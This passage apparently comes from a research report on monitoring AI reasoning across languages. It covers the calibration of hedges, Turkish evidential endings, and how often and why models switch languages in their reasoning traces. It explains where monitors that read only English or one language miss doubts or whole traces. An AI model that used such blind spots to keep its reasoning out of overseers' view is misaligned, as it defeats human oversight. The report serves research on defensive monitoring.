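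A weakener with a low base rate helps identify wrong answers only if it occurs more often in them than in right ones, so P(weakener | wrong) also matters. If weakeners occurred in 4% of both wrong and right English answers, a flagged answer would still have a 19% chance of being wrong, the same as any other answer.

The Llama models came close to this. Their accuracy was about the same whether they used weak, moderate or strong markers. The larger one, Llama 3.1 70B, got 66% of its German answers wrong, both overall and when it used strong markers. Its strong markers in German were therefore no evidence that an answer was right, however often it used them.

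A monitor's designers would therefore need labelled examples from each model in each language to find out which markers go with errors. In Mandarin, GPT-4o used a strengthener in four out of five marked answers, so the absence of a strengthener might be a more useful sign of error than the presence of a weakener. Rathi and colleagues did not test this as a monitoring rule.

Examples from one kind of task may not be enough either. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) examined 13 models on 11 datasets. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more responses to the same question and counting how many did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged these estimates over all the sentences with "I think" to get a confidence value for that phrase for a particular model and dataset.

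For GPT-5, these values predicted the model's confidence in new sentences from the same dataset with an average error of 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1. On other datasets the error rose to 0.26. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose less, from 0.08 to 0.12, but its markers all had similar values, so a monitor would learn little from whether Gemini wrote "probably" or "possibly".

### How people read the same markers

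Some monitors are people, and how they read also varies with the language. Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of three language pairs, English-French, English-German and English-Japanese. They left out Mandarin because the models had produced too few weakeners in it. Each participant saw 60 difficult geography questions, such as "What is the capital of Kiribati?", with 30 in English and 30 in the other language. Participants saw only the beginning of an AI's answer to each question, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to use the answer or look it up themselves.

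Participants relied on marked answers more often in Japanese than in English, whether the marker was weak, moderate or strong. The same people thus gave less weight to expressions of doubt in Japanese than in English. Reliance in French and German did not differ significantly from reliance in English for weak or moderate markers.

People relied on answers with strengtheners 79% of the time in Japanese and 66% of the time in English. Multiplying these rates by GPT-4o's error rates gives an estimated 11.7% chance in Japanese, and 7.5% in English, that someone relies on a wrong answer when it has a strengthener. GPT-4o's extra hedging in Japanese therefore does not make readers as cautious as an English speaker might expect. A human monitor can reasonably discount a very common marker, but could then miss cases where the doubt is real.

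A newer study, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026), asked people how sure the AI sounded instead of whether they would use its answer. GPT-5 mini wrote answers with different degrees of confidence in seven languages. For each of 80 answers per language, seven to ten native speakers gave the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to assign to it.

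Italian and Hindi speakers gave the least confident phrases higher values than most other groups did, while Japanese speakers gave the most confident phrases lower values. These results are consistent with the bilingual study, because people may act on an answer that sounds less than certain.

Speakers of the same language also disagreed about some phrases. For a quarter of the Japanese phrases and 14% of the English ones, the raters' ranges fell into two groups that did not overlap. One such phrase was 断言はできませんが、aかもしれません ("I can't say for certain, but it may be a"). Some raters apparently added the two hedges together and put the confidence near zero, while others read them as ordinary mild doubt. A single number for this phrase would hide that disagreement.

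### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Researchers often measure the average gap between the two, called the expected calibration error, which is 0 when calibration is perfect.

Terranova and colleagues also measured calibration in 23 open-weight model variants with up to 32 billion parameters. They compared several ways of obtaining a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions:

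- the probability the model gives to its chosen option;
- how often it chooses the same option in ten attempts;
- a percentage that it states;
- a hedge that it writes, which the researchers converted to a range of probabilities using the human ratings.

Averaged over these methods, the models were significantly better calibrated in English than in every other language except French. They also answered more questions correctly in English, but this explained only part of the difference in calibration. Language remained a clear factor, particularly for hedges.

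Option probabilities were the best calibrated, and stated percentages were the worst. Asking for a hedge also affected the option probabilities, so the request can alter the confidence it is meant to measure. The calibration error of the option probabilities was 0.11 when the model only had to choose a letter, and 0.28 when it also had to express its confidence in words and was given examples to follow.

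In a smaller test with open-ended questions, the hedges had an AUROC of 0.56. Here, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer came with a more confident phrase than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5, so these hedges were of almost no use for finding errors. The models in this test were fairly small, with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Terranova and colleagues also warn that GPT-5 mini's phrases may follow English patterns, in which case the ratings could miss ways of hedging specific to other languages.

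#### Language or missing knowledge

A model can be poorly calibrated in a language because of the language itself or because the model knows too little about what speakers of that language ask. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) separated these two causes for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using English and Marathi, a language of western India. The models stated their chance of success as a percentage before and after answering each question.

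When Kale translated English trivia, mathematics and logic questions into Marathi, the models' calibration patterns stayed largely the same. Calibration was much worse on 201 questions that native speakers had written about local events and public information. For these models, missing knowledge seems to matter more than the language. This is a problem for monitoring because people who write in Marathi are also more likely to ask about local matters.

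The type of task had a large effect even within English. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its confidence after answering, its calibration error was 0.08 on trivia and 0.47 on logic puzzles. Kale measured percentages that the models gave in reply to separate prompts, so the result does not show that their spontaneous hedges transfer equally well from English to Marathi.

Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, made models overconfident in languages with little training text, according to *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026). This happened even when the tuning data did not include those languages, and without any gain in accuracy. A developer who tunes a model in English could therefore make it express less doubt in other languages without noticing.

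#### The language of the confidence question

When an overseer asks a model whether its answer is right, the language of the request can also affect the result. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) had ten small open-weight models judge their own answers as true or false. They kept each answer fixed and varied only the language of the instruction asking for the judgement, across six languages.

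Changing the language of the instruction shifted the average calibration error by up to 0.04, but the effect on a single answer could be much larger. One correct French answer received a confidence of 1.00 when the instruction was in English or French, and below 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi. The models had to choose between the English words "True" and "False" in every case, which may have contributed.

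Asking everything in English makes the scores look more uniform but can hide real differences. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) applied the same true-or-false method to mathematics problems in several languages, always with an English instruction. The calibration error was nearly identical across languages, while it varied widely with three other methods. The paper attributes this to the English instruction dominating the result, so that the score reflected little of the multilingual content. The follow-up questions that OpenAI found useful in its monitoring tests could have the same weakness if an overseer asks them only in English.

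Yeom and colleagues found that grading can also introduce errors. An automated judge accepted many wrong multiple-choice answers, which shrank the measured accuracy gap between English and Hindi questions from 20 percentage points to 4. Calibration figures based on such a judge would be wrong too, because calibration compares confidence with correctness.

### Turkish endings and trusted sources

The studies so far mostly look at individual words and phrases. Karakaş and Şimşek tested whether models choose Turkish verb endings the way people do. In their experiment with sentences like the one about the water supply, 75 native speakers each filled in the last word of 20 sentences with a trusted source, 20 with a doubtful source and 20 unrelated sentences.

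| Source | *-DI* | *-mIş* | Other completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 48.5% | 23.1% | 28.4% |
| Doubtful | 36.5% | 33.9% | 29.5% |

The effect of trust was a tendency and not a rule, since *-DI* remained slightly more common even after doubtful sources.

Karakaş and Şimşek then gave 200 such sentences to ten models, some multilingual and others built or tuned for Turkish. They used three separate prompts to ask the models to fill the gap freely, to fill it with a past-tense form, or to choose between two given forms. Many of the free completions had neither ending, and one model, Trendyol-LLM-7B, produced no usable completion.

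Two models partly reproduced the human pattern. For Google's Gemma-3-27B-IT, the share of *-DI* among usable free completions fell from 98.5% after trusted sources to 88.9% after doubtful ones. It fell by a similar amount when the prompt asked for the past tense. For Gemma-2-9B-IT-TR, an earlier Gemma model with extra Turkish training, the share fell from 98.8% to 91.9% in the free test but did not change significantly in the past-tense test. A third model, Orbita-v0.1, showed the opposite of the human pattern in the free test, using *-DI* more often after doubtful sources.

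When the models had to choose between two forms, most shifted slightly in the same direction as people, but no model's shift remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The models that gave usable choices picked the expected ending only 50% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Gemma-3-27B-IT wrote *-mIş* only 24 times in the free test, and 21 of those followed a doubtful source. The ending was therefore a better clue to a doubtful source than it was for people, who used 59% of their *-mIş* forms after doubtful sources. But the model also wrote *-DI* 168 times after doubtful sources and 195 times after trusted ones, so its *-DI* was close to a default and gave almost no indication that the source was reliable. The counts include three runs of each sentence, so they represent fewer than 24 independent cases of *-mIş*.

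If a model overuses *-DI* in this way while reasoning, the ending is weak evidence that the model saw what it reports, such as a program passing its tests. Gap-filling tasks cannot show how models choose endings in a trace, where they write whole passages and may have seen the evidence. The tested models are also small or old by late-2026 standards.

Newer models do respond to English phrases that mark information as hearsay. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models for the probability of a claim before and after giving them a relevant new sentence, which began either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 model configurations, including some with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the estimates moved 2 to 9 percentage points less when the information was hearsay. In some configurations, hearsay also made an estimate more likely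 to move in the wrong direction, so discounting the report does not fully explain the effect.

*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) found that the wording of false claims had a comparable effect on 18 open-weight models. A user's claim that London "might be" the capital of France, or that the user's brother believes it is, tended to persuade the models less than other wordings. An appeal to an authority, such as the World Factbook, tended to persuade them more. Both studies tested how models read English markers of doubt and source. Choosing the right ending when writing Turkish is a different task, so a model that reads the English markers well could still use *-DI* almost everywhere.

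## How often models mix languages while reasoning

In the tests of hedges and verb endings, researchers chose the language in advance. A model writing a reasoning trace can choose the language itself and switch partway through. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model is asked in English how many of the first hundred positive integers are divisible by 3, 4 and 5. The model works out in English that such numbers are multiples of 60. It then switches to Chinese to check that the next multiple, 120, is too large, a step that a reader who knows no Chinese would miss. It returns to English to conclude that there is only one such number.

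A model can reason in a different language from the prompt's without mixing languages. For example, a trace written entirely in Chinese in response to an Arabic question contains no mixing, but a monitor that can read only Arabic and English still can't follow it.

### Measuring the mixture

Wang and colleagues split each trace at its line breaks and ran fastText, a program that identifies languages, on every line. They worked out each language's share of a trace, averaged the shares over all the traces in a dataset, and calculated the entropy of the result:

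H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of one language, and the sum runs over all the languages. If the shares are 0.5 for English, 0.3 for French and 0.2 for Chinese, the three terms are 0.347, 0.361 and 0.322 with natural logarithms, so H is about 1.03. H is 0 for a single language, 0.69 for an even split between two, and 1.10 for an even split among three.

Entropy measures how evenly the text is divided among languages, but not which languages they are. A model answering Hindi questions scores 0 whether it reasons entirely in English or entirely in Hindi. The averaging also hides where the switches happen. If half of the traces are all French and the other half all English, the entropy is 0.69, the same as if every trace were half French and half English. In the first case, an operator could check the language once per trace and pass the text to someone who reads it, while in the second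 every reader would need both languages.

Detecting languages line by line can also miss single words in another language. A detector will probably label the line "So the answer 可能 is 12" as English, although its only sign of doubt is 可能, the Chinese word for "possibly". Wang and colleagues marked a line as unknown if fastText's confidence in its label was below 0.5. They note that such lines usually mix several languages or consist mostly of symbols.

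In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) instead label individual words and use several measures from research on how bilingual people switch languages. The table applies three of these measures, along with entropy, to two versions of an invented trace. Both versions have ten lines of ten words, with 90 English words and 10 Chinese words in total. In one version, the Chinese words fill a line in the middle. In the other, each line has one Chinese word somewhere inside it.

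| Measure | What it captures | One Chinese line | One Chinese word per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy over lines | How evenly languages share the lines | 0.33 | 0 |
| Entropy over words | How evenly languages share the words | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Code-mixing index | Share of words outside the main language | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Multilingual index | Evenness on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Integration index | Share of neighbouring word pairs that differ in language | 0.02 | 0.20 |

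The line-based score falls to 0 when the Chinese words are scattered, assuming the detector labels each line by its main language. Of the word-based measures, only the integration index distinguishes the two versions, because it counts switches between languages as well as words.

Word labels can also be wrong. In a check on 140 examples, Lin and Jurgens' labels were right for 93.3% of words. At that rate, a trace of 1,000 words would contain about 67 wrong labels, enough to cause a few foreign words to be missed or falsely counted. Words spelled the same in two languages are especially hard to label. Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2025), in *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling*, found that their software mistook the German word *also* ("therefore") for the English one, so they left languages written in the Latin alphabet out of their analysis of mixing.

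Counting words doesn't show whether a switch makes sense. Lin and Jurgens had a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, rate how natural the mixed text was and whether it used the right terms. With Burmese prompts, the traces scored high for fluency but lower for accuracy, so a passage that reads smoothly may still contain the wrong word. The fluency ratings are only a rough guide, since the model's ratings of another set of mixed-language text had a correlation of 0.45 with existing ratings.

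### Patterns in the first reasoning models

Wang and colleagues tested twelve models on two sets of questions. The models were DeepSeek-R1, six smaller models distilled from it (trained on its output), four Qwen models and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

The first set consisted of logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. The model has to work out that Zoey is the knave. The puzzles were in six languages and had seven levels of difficulty, ranging from two characters to eight. The second set covered 18 subjects from a translated version of the MMLU exam, in 15 languages.

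Mixing was most common when the prompt was in neither English nor Chinese. When given Arabic puzzles, for example, R1-Distill-Llama-70B produced lines that the detector labelled as Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese. Some of the lines labelled Persian may have been Arabic, because the two languages share most of their alphabet.

The next table shows the entropy on the puzzles for DeepSeek-R1 and three other models. For those three, the arrow points from the score before distillation to the score after.

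| Prompt language | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.06 | 0.07 → 0.06 | 0.25 → 0.39 | 0.08 → 0.51 |
| Chinese | 0.08 | 0.10 → 0.11 | 0.26 → 0.09 | 0.07 → 0.12 |
| English | 0.02 | 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.00 → 0.01 |
| French | 0.48 | 0.32 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.64 | 0.12 → 0.43 |
| Hindi | 0.22 | 0.05 → 0.32 | 0.14 → 0.24 | 0.14 → 0.18 |
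| Japanese | 0.01 | 0.04 → 0.01 | 0.12 → 0.16 | 0.00 → 0.14 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.17 → 0.26 | 0.07 → 0.23 |

The general pattern has exceptions. DeepSeek-R1 scored lower with Arabic and Japanese prompts than with Chinese ones, and three of the four reasoning models scored highest with French prompts, even though French has plenty of training text. A low score can mean that the model reasoned entirely in a language other than the prompt's, so the table cannot show which traces a speaker of the prompt's language could read.

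Average entropy rose after distillation in all three pairs, with the largest rise, from 0.07 to 0.23, in the Llama model. If a dataset contained only two languages, these scores would mean that about 1% and 6% of the text was in the second language (with natural logarithms). But in Chinese, the larger Qwen model's entropy fell from 0.26 to 0.09. The original models were not reasoning models, so the comparison combines the effect of the new training data with that of writing long traces.

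#### Difficulty and subject

Entropy mostly rose with the number of characters in the puzzle, across models and languages. In school and university subjects, it mostly rose with the level of education. In mathematics, R1-Distill-Llama-70B's entropy was 0.11 on elementary questions, 0.32 at high-school level and 0.39 at college level. Qwen3-32B's rose from 0.04 to 0.27 and then 0.35, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's from 0.51 to 0.74 and then 0.84. A few results were flat, such as R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's 0.21 in chemistry at both high-school and college level.

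Models mixed languages more on science and mathematics questions than on questions in the humanities, social sciences and other fields. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain this, since the models were about as accurate in both groups.

Formulas may explain some of the gap between subjects. Advanced mathematics has many lines of symbols that belong to no particular language, and mislabeling them could raise the entropy without any real switch. This is less of a concern for the puzzles, which need little notation. The models in the table scored at most 0.02 on English puzzles, so the detector found almost no false mixing there. The rise with difficulty is therefore better supported than the gap between subjects. Wang and colleagues left out traces that never reached an answer, so their results do not show how models mix languages when they get stuck.

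The final answers were mostly in the prompt's language, even when the traces were mixed, so the replies gave little sign of the mixing.

### Quote-and-think

Yong and colleagues studied a more orderly kind of mixing in s1, a family of Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on 1,000 English problems with traces from DeepSeek-R1. They gave the models 250 school mathematics problems in several languages and analysed the mixing in Japanese, Russian, Thai and Chinese.

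The original Qwen models replied in the language of the question, even when the prompt contained eight solved examples in English. After the extra training, they reasoned and answered mainly in English. For each of the four languages, at least 92.5% of the sentences in the traces were entirely in English. Most of the remaining sentences followed a pattern that the researchers call *quote-and-think*, in which the model quotes a phrase from the question in its original language and discusses it in English.

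In one Japanese problem, a robe takes two rolls of blue fibre and half as much white fibre, and the task is to find the total number of rolls. The model's trace quotes 白色の繊維をその半分用いる and translates it as "white fibers the half amount". After a check on whether その ("that" or "its") refers to the blue fibre, the model concludes that it does and adds two and one to get three. The trace also includes a remark that a slightly different Japanese phrase would have changed the sum.

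A monitor that reads only English can detect the hesitation here, but it can't judge whether the Japanese wording is really ambiguous or whether the model has translated it correctly. Language-mixing scores would give little warning, because a detector working line by line would probably label nearly all of this trace as English.

Some switches did not follow the pattern of quoting phrases from the question. Sometimes, especially with Russian questions, the trace changed to Russian for whole sentences before returning to English. In other sentences the foreign words had no quotation marks, but s1-32B had still taken them from the question in at least 70% of these cases. The quoting habit probably comes from the English training examples, 68.3% of which quoted phrases and then discussed them.

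Lin and Jurgens studied traces from 17 models and found that, like s1, the models often switched languages to quote the prompt, and that they also often switched to translate it into a language with more training text. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) reports that a Qwen model trained with the s1 method reasoned in English first and then replied in the prompt's language, occasionally adding a short chain of thought in that language. A monitor that reads only this short chain could miss doubts that appear in the English reasoning.

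### Newer models

The models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) examined newer models with prompts in 11 languages. It used translated problems from the AIME mathematics competition and INCLUDE, a set of multiple-choice questions about regional knowledge.

| Model | Thinking language on mathematics | Thinking language on regional knowledge |
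|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Almost entirely English | 89–100% English |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking-2507 | Mostly English | 100% prompt language |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93–100% English | 92–100% English |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Almost entirely English | 91–99% English |
| GLM-4.7 | 93–100% English for most prompt languages | 92–100% English |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 33–100% prompt language | 33–100% prompt language |

A monitor that reads English could follow most traces from four of the six models, whatever the prompt's language. One of the four is GLM-4.7, an open-weight model from a Chinese company. MiMo-V2-Flash, also Chinese, is much less predictable. On regional questions, it reasoned in the prompt's language 100% of the time for Telugu prompts, 84% for Spanish and 60% for Bengali.

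Qwen3-235B may be the hardest model to monitor, because its thinking language depends on the task. An operator who tested an English monitor on its mathematics traces could conclude that it works for every prompt language, and then find that the model's traces about local history or law are in Bengali. These figures describe only the overall thinking language, so a trace that counts as English may still contain foreign words.

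#### Sudden changes of language

A model can almost entirely stop reasoning in the prompt's language when problems get harder. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) gave models mathematics problems at four levels of difficulty and told them to reason in the prompt's language. On Bengali problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reasoned in Bengali in 97.9% of traces at the lowest level and 1.6% at the next. For Telugu, the share fell from 99.2% to 11.7%. For Russian, it declined gradually, from 97.1% at the lowest level to 86.7% at the highest.

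Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 showed no such drop in Arabic because it didn't reason in Arabic at any level. Since the models had instructions about the language, these results don't show which language they would have chosen on their own.

The Bengali result also shows that entropy can stay almost the same when the main language of the traces changes. If each trace was in one language and all the non-Bengali ones were in English, the entropy would be about 0.10 at the lowest level and 0.08 at the next, even though almost every trace changed language. An operator who tracks only the amount of mixing could miss this change, so the share of each language needs monitoring too.

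#### English or Chinese

Lin and Jurgens' sample covers 23 prompt languages. For most of them, the mixed traces were mainly in English, but prompts in Arabic, Hindi and Thai often led to traces that were mostly Chinese with some of the prompt's language mixed in. A monitor that can read only English and the user's language would miss most of the text in those traces.

The result pools many models, and individual models can behave differently. *HealMed* (2026), a study of medical questions, looked at 15 responses per language from the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-72B. All seven visible Thai traces were mainly in English, often opening with "Okay, let's think". Seven of the nine visible Japanese traces were mainly in Japanese. These samples are tiny, but they are a reason not to assume that every model treats Thai prompts the same way.

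Lin and Jurgens also contrast their results with a 2026 study by Winata and colleagues, which found that reasoning traces were consistently in English. Winata and colleagues tested nine models with prompts that deliberately mixed languages, whereas Lin and Jurgens used prompts in one language. Both results may therefore be right for the conditions under which they were obtained.

#### Where figures are missing

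Some developers train their models to avoid mixing languages. According to *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), the training of Magistral and MAI-Thinking-1 includes a reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek-R1's training also included such a reward, but Wang and colleagues still found mixing in its traces.

Skorobogat and colleagues also tested how well GLM-5 and Qwen3.5-397B translate, but they left both models out of their breakdown of thinking languages. None of the studies above measures GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra, the models that produced the less encouraging monitoring results of late 2026. When a model's interface returns only a summary of the reasoning, only the developer can count the languages in the original traces.

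## Why models switch languages and what a switch signals

Much of the language mixing in reasoning traces seems to come from training. Models mix little after training on polished human answers, and some mix far more after training that rewards only correct results. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tracks this change in two families of Chinese-English models and tests whether the switches help. In its examples, some switches come with hesitation while others only supply a technical term, so it is unclear what a monitor should infer from a switch alone.

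### Mixing at each stage of training

Li and colleagues gave ten models the 500 school and early university mathematics problems in MATH500, in both English and Chinese. They removed formulas, single letters and names such as "sin", then counted every switch between Chinese characters and English words in the remaining text, even if only a single English word appeared in a Chinese line.

The models had been through different stages of training:

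- **Pretraining** teaches a model to predict text from the web and books. Most documents are in one language, but a few mix them.
- **Instruction tuning** uses example answers, nearly all in one language, and human ratings that favour such answers.
- **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards** lets the model attempt problems and rewards it when an automatic check finds the final answer correct.

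The table shows the results for Chinese prompts.

| Model | Latest stage | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Text not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruction tuning | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Verifiable rewards | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | Verifiable rewards | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
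| DeepSeek-V3 | Instruction tuning | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Verifiable rewards | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Verifiable rewards | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

With English prompts, even QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages in only three of 500 problems (0.6%). When these models mix languages, it is mostly English appearing in Chinese text. Li and colleagues suspect that the later QwQ-32B mixes less than the preview because its developer added some constraint on language.

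The DeepSeek results are harder to explain because R1 switched languages in more than twice as many problems as R1-Zero in Li and colleagues' test, when its training should have made it mix less. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the developer's own account, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe mixing as a problem of R1-Zero, which they trained only with rewards for correct answers and the right format. They suggest the cause may be the underlying model's training text, which was mostly Chinese and English. For R1, they added a reward for keeping to one language.

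Li and colleagues think their use of greedy decoding may be responsible. A model normally picks each next word at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has computed. Under greedy decoding it always takes the most probable word, so it never makes a switch that is possible but less probable than continuing in the same language. This could explain why R1-Zero mixed languages less than its developer reported, but not why R1 mixed them more than R1-Zero, since both models used greedy decoding. The ranking also depends on the measure. R1-Zero wrote 0.82% of its text in the other language, about twice R1's share, so it switched less often but for longer stretches.

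R1-Zero offers a simpler comparison than other models because it went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without instruction tuning. Its pretrained base model switched languages in 32.2% of problems, but Li and colleagues disregard that figure because the model often produced irrelevant text. The evidence that reinforcement learning causes mixing therefore comes mostly from the QwQ models, which may differ from related models in more than their reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues call the causal claim preliminary.

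### Why a reward for the answer leaves the language free

In instruction tuning, a model learns to reproduce an example word for word, so it learns the example's language as well. A reward for the final answer works differently. In the method used for R1-Zero, the model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, and training compares each attempt's reward *r* with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

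Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a Chinese-language problem and earns 1 point for each correct attempt and 0 for each wrong one. Four attempts mix in some English, and three of those are correct. The other six are entirely in Chinese, and two of those are correct. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives every correct attempt an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1. The mixed attempts average +0.5 and the Chinese ones −0.33, so training favours mixing even though the reward depends only on correctness. If both groups were correct equally often, training would favour neither.

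Li and colleagues looked for this pattern in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using checkpoints saved during its reinforcement learning. The share of responses with a language switch rose from 25% at the start to 100% after 1,800 steps. Mixed-language responses scored higher than single-language ones at the first four checkpoints (0.66 to 0.41 at step 600, for example). At step 1,200, single-language responses scored slightly higher, 0.61 to 0.56, but the share of mixed responses kept rising. The percentages are all multiples of 1/64, so each checkpoint may rest on as few as 64 responses. This small model may also not be typical, because it switched on English prompts and the larger R1 models never did in the main test.

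Li, Li and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* They first trained Qwen3-4B on translated traces in six languages to reason in the language of the prompt. It then did so in 99.4% of its responses to prompts in Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian. They continued training it with reinforcement learning in two ways. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model went back to English, and the share of responses that reasoned in the prompt's language fell to 8.7%. When they also rewarded using the prompt's language, the share was 99.8%. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 60.5% and 60.1% respectively.

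Hongyang Li and colleagues ran each version only once, and the two differed in some other settings, such as maximum response length. Those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 91 percentage points. The return to English is still puzzling, because the similar accuracy suggests that English had no lasting advantage. One possible reason is that English attempts received more reward early on. Before the reinforcement learning, 21.1% of the non-English responses never finished, mostly because they got stuck in loops, compared with 3.2% of the English ones, and an unfinished response gets no reward.

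This model's traces ended up mostly in English rather than in an even mixture, so rewarding only the answer does not necessarily produce mixing. An answer-only reward removes the pressure to stay in the prompt's language, and the model can move towards whichever language makes reward easiest to get.

Switching languages can be useful. In *Beyond English-Centric Training*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on German mathematics problems. It averaged 71.5% on a test in ten languages when trained with reinforcement learning, and 46.3% when trained on supervised examples. They suggest that one possible reason for the better result is that the model reasoned in a language other than the question's.

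A shift in reasoning language during training can also have side effects. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a model trained to reason sometimes in English and sometimes in Chinese about two groups of questions. When it reasoned in Chinese about the first group, it refused to answer. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to the second group only, without rewarding either language. Scores on the second group improved, but performance on the first collapsed because the training had made the model more likely to reason in Chinese, which led to refusals there. The researchers had deliberately trained the model to link Chinese reasoning with refusal, so the experiment cannot show how often such links arise by themselves. But it gives developers a reason to investigate when a model's reasoning language shifts during training,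 even if its scores are rising.

### Whether switching improves the answers

To find out whether mixing helps, Yihao Li and colleagues prevented QwQ-32B-Preview from writing English words in response to Chinese prompts. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 problems, but its accuracy improved on 118 fill-in questions from the Gaokao, the Chinese university entrance exam. Li and colleagues explain the difference by saying that the model handles Gaokao questions better in Chinese, because they appear mostly in Chinese in its training text, but habitually switches to English. They also note that blocking words may itself lower accuracy, in which case the MATH500 drop would overstate the effect of losing English.

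They then studied individual switches by letting the model finish its response twice, once with the switch and once without. In some places they forced a switch that the model had not made. Of the 2,144 cases in the MATH500 test data, 241 switches turned a wrong answer into a right one and 204 did the opposite. The other 1,699, or 79%, did not change whether the answer was right.

Finally, they trained a probe to predict from the model's activations whether a switch would help, and used it to block or force switches as the model wrote. This raised accuracy by an average of 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 points on the Gaokao questions over five random splits, each with a fifth of the problems held out for testing. Each Gaokao test set had about 24 questions, so a gain of 2.92 points is less than one extra correct answer per test. About two thirds of the probe's interventions on the Gaokao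 questions favoured English, so it was not simply keeping the model in Chinese.

*x1* (2026), a study of a model trained to adapt its thinking language, also found slightly larger gains in responses that mixed languages more than the original model's did. On translated competition problems, the net benefit was 0.85% for responses with more mixing and 0.11% for those with less. This correlation does not show that mixing caused the larger gains.

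Li and colleagues show that access to English can help a model solve problems posed in Chinese. They conclude that the model mixes languages as a deliberate strategy, but a habit that training reinforced because it often helped would produce the same results. It would also explain the failure on the Gaokao, where the model kept switching although it did better without switching.

### Four kinds of switch

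Li and colleagues sorted the switches in QwQ-32B-Preview's traces into four kinds. The examples below are theirs.

| Kind | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Short phrase, for precision or brevity | 因为除法会 undefined | because the division becomes undefined |
| Technical term | 这看起来有点像 Cauchy 方程的变种 | This looks a bit like a variant of the Cauchy equation |
| Stock phrase | wait a minute, 我需要确认一下这个结论 | Wait a minute, I need to check this conclusion |
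| Full change of language when stuck | 也许我还需要进一步化简。或者，maybe I made a mistake… | Perhaps I still need to simplify further. Or maybe I made a mistake… |

Short phrases were the most common kind of switch. Li and colleagues point out that "undefined" is clearer than its Chinese equivalents, since 无意义 can also mean "meaningless" and 未定义 can mean that nobody has defined something yet. The model also processes "undefined" as one unit instead of two. A switch like this doesn't indicate whether the model is in doubt. In one trace, the model repeatedly switches to English for "undefined", "positive *y*-axis" and "radians" while converting the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates, a fairly easy problem that it solves correctly.

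Technical terms can even draw attention away from doubt. In the Cauchy example, the only English word is a mathematician's name, while the hedge, 看起来有点像 ("looks a bit like"), is in Chinese, so a monitor that reads only English would miss it.

#### "Wait" and "maybe" in Chinese sentences

A stock phrase can be in English when the rest of the sentence is in another language. When the model writes "maybe我需要找到一个多项式" ("maybe I need to find a polynomial"), the only English word is the one that marks doubt. A program that counts English hedges would catch it, but a reader who knows only English would not learn what the model was unsure about.

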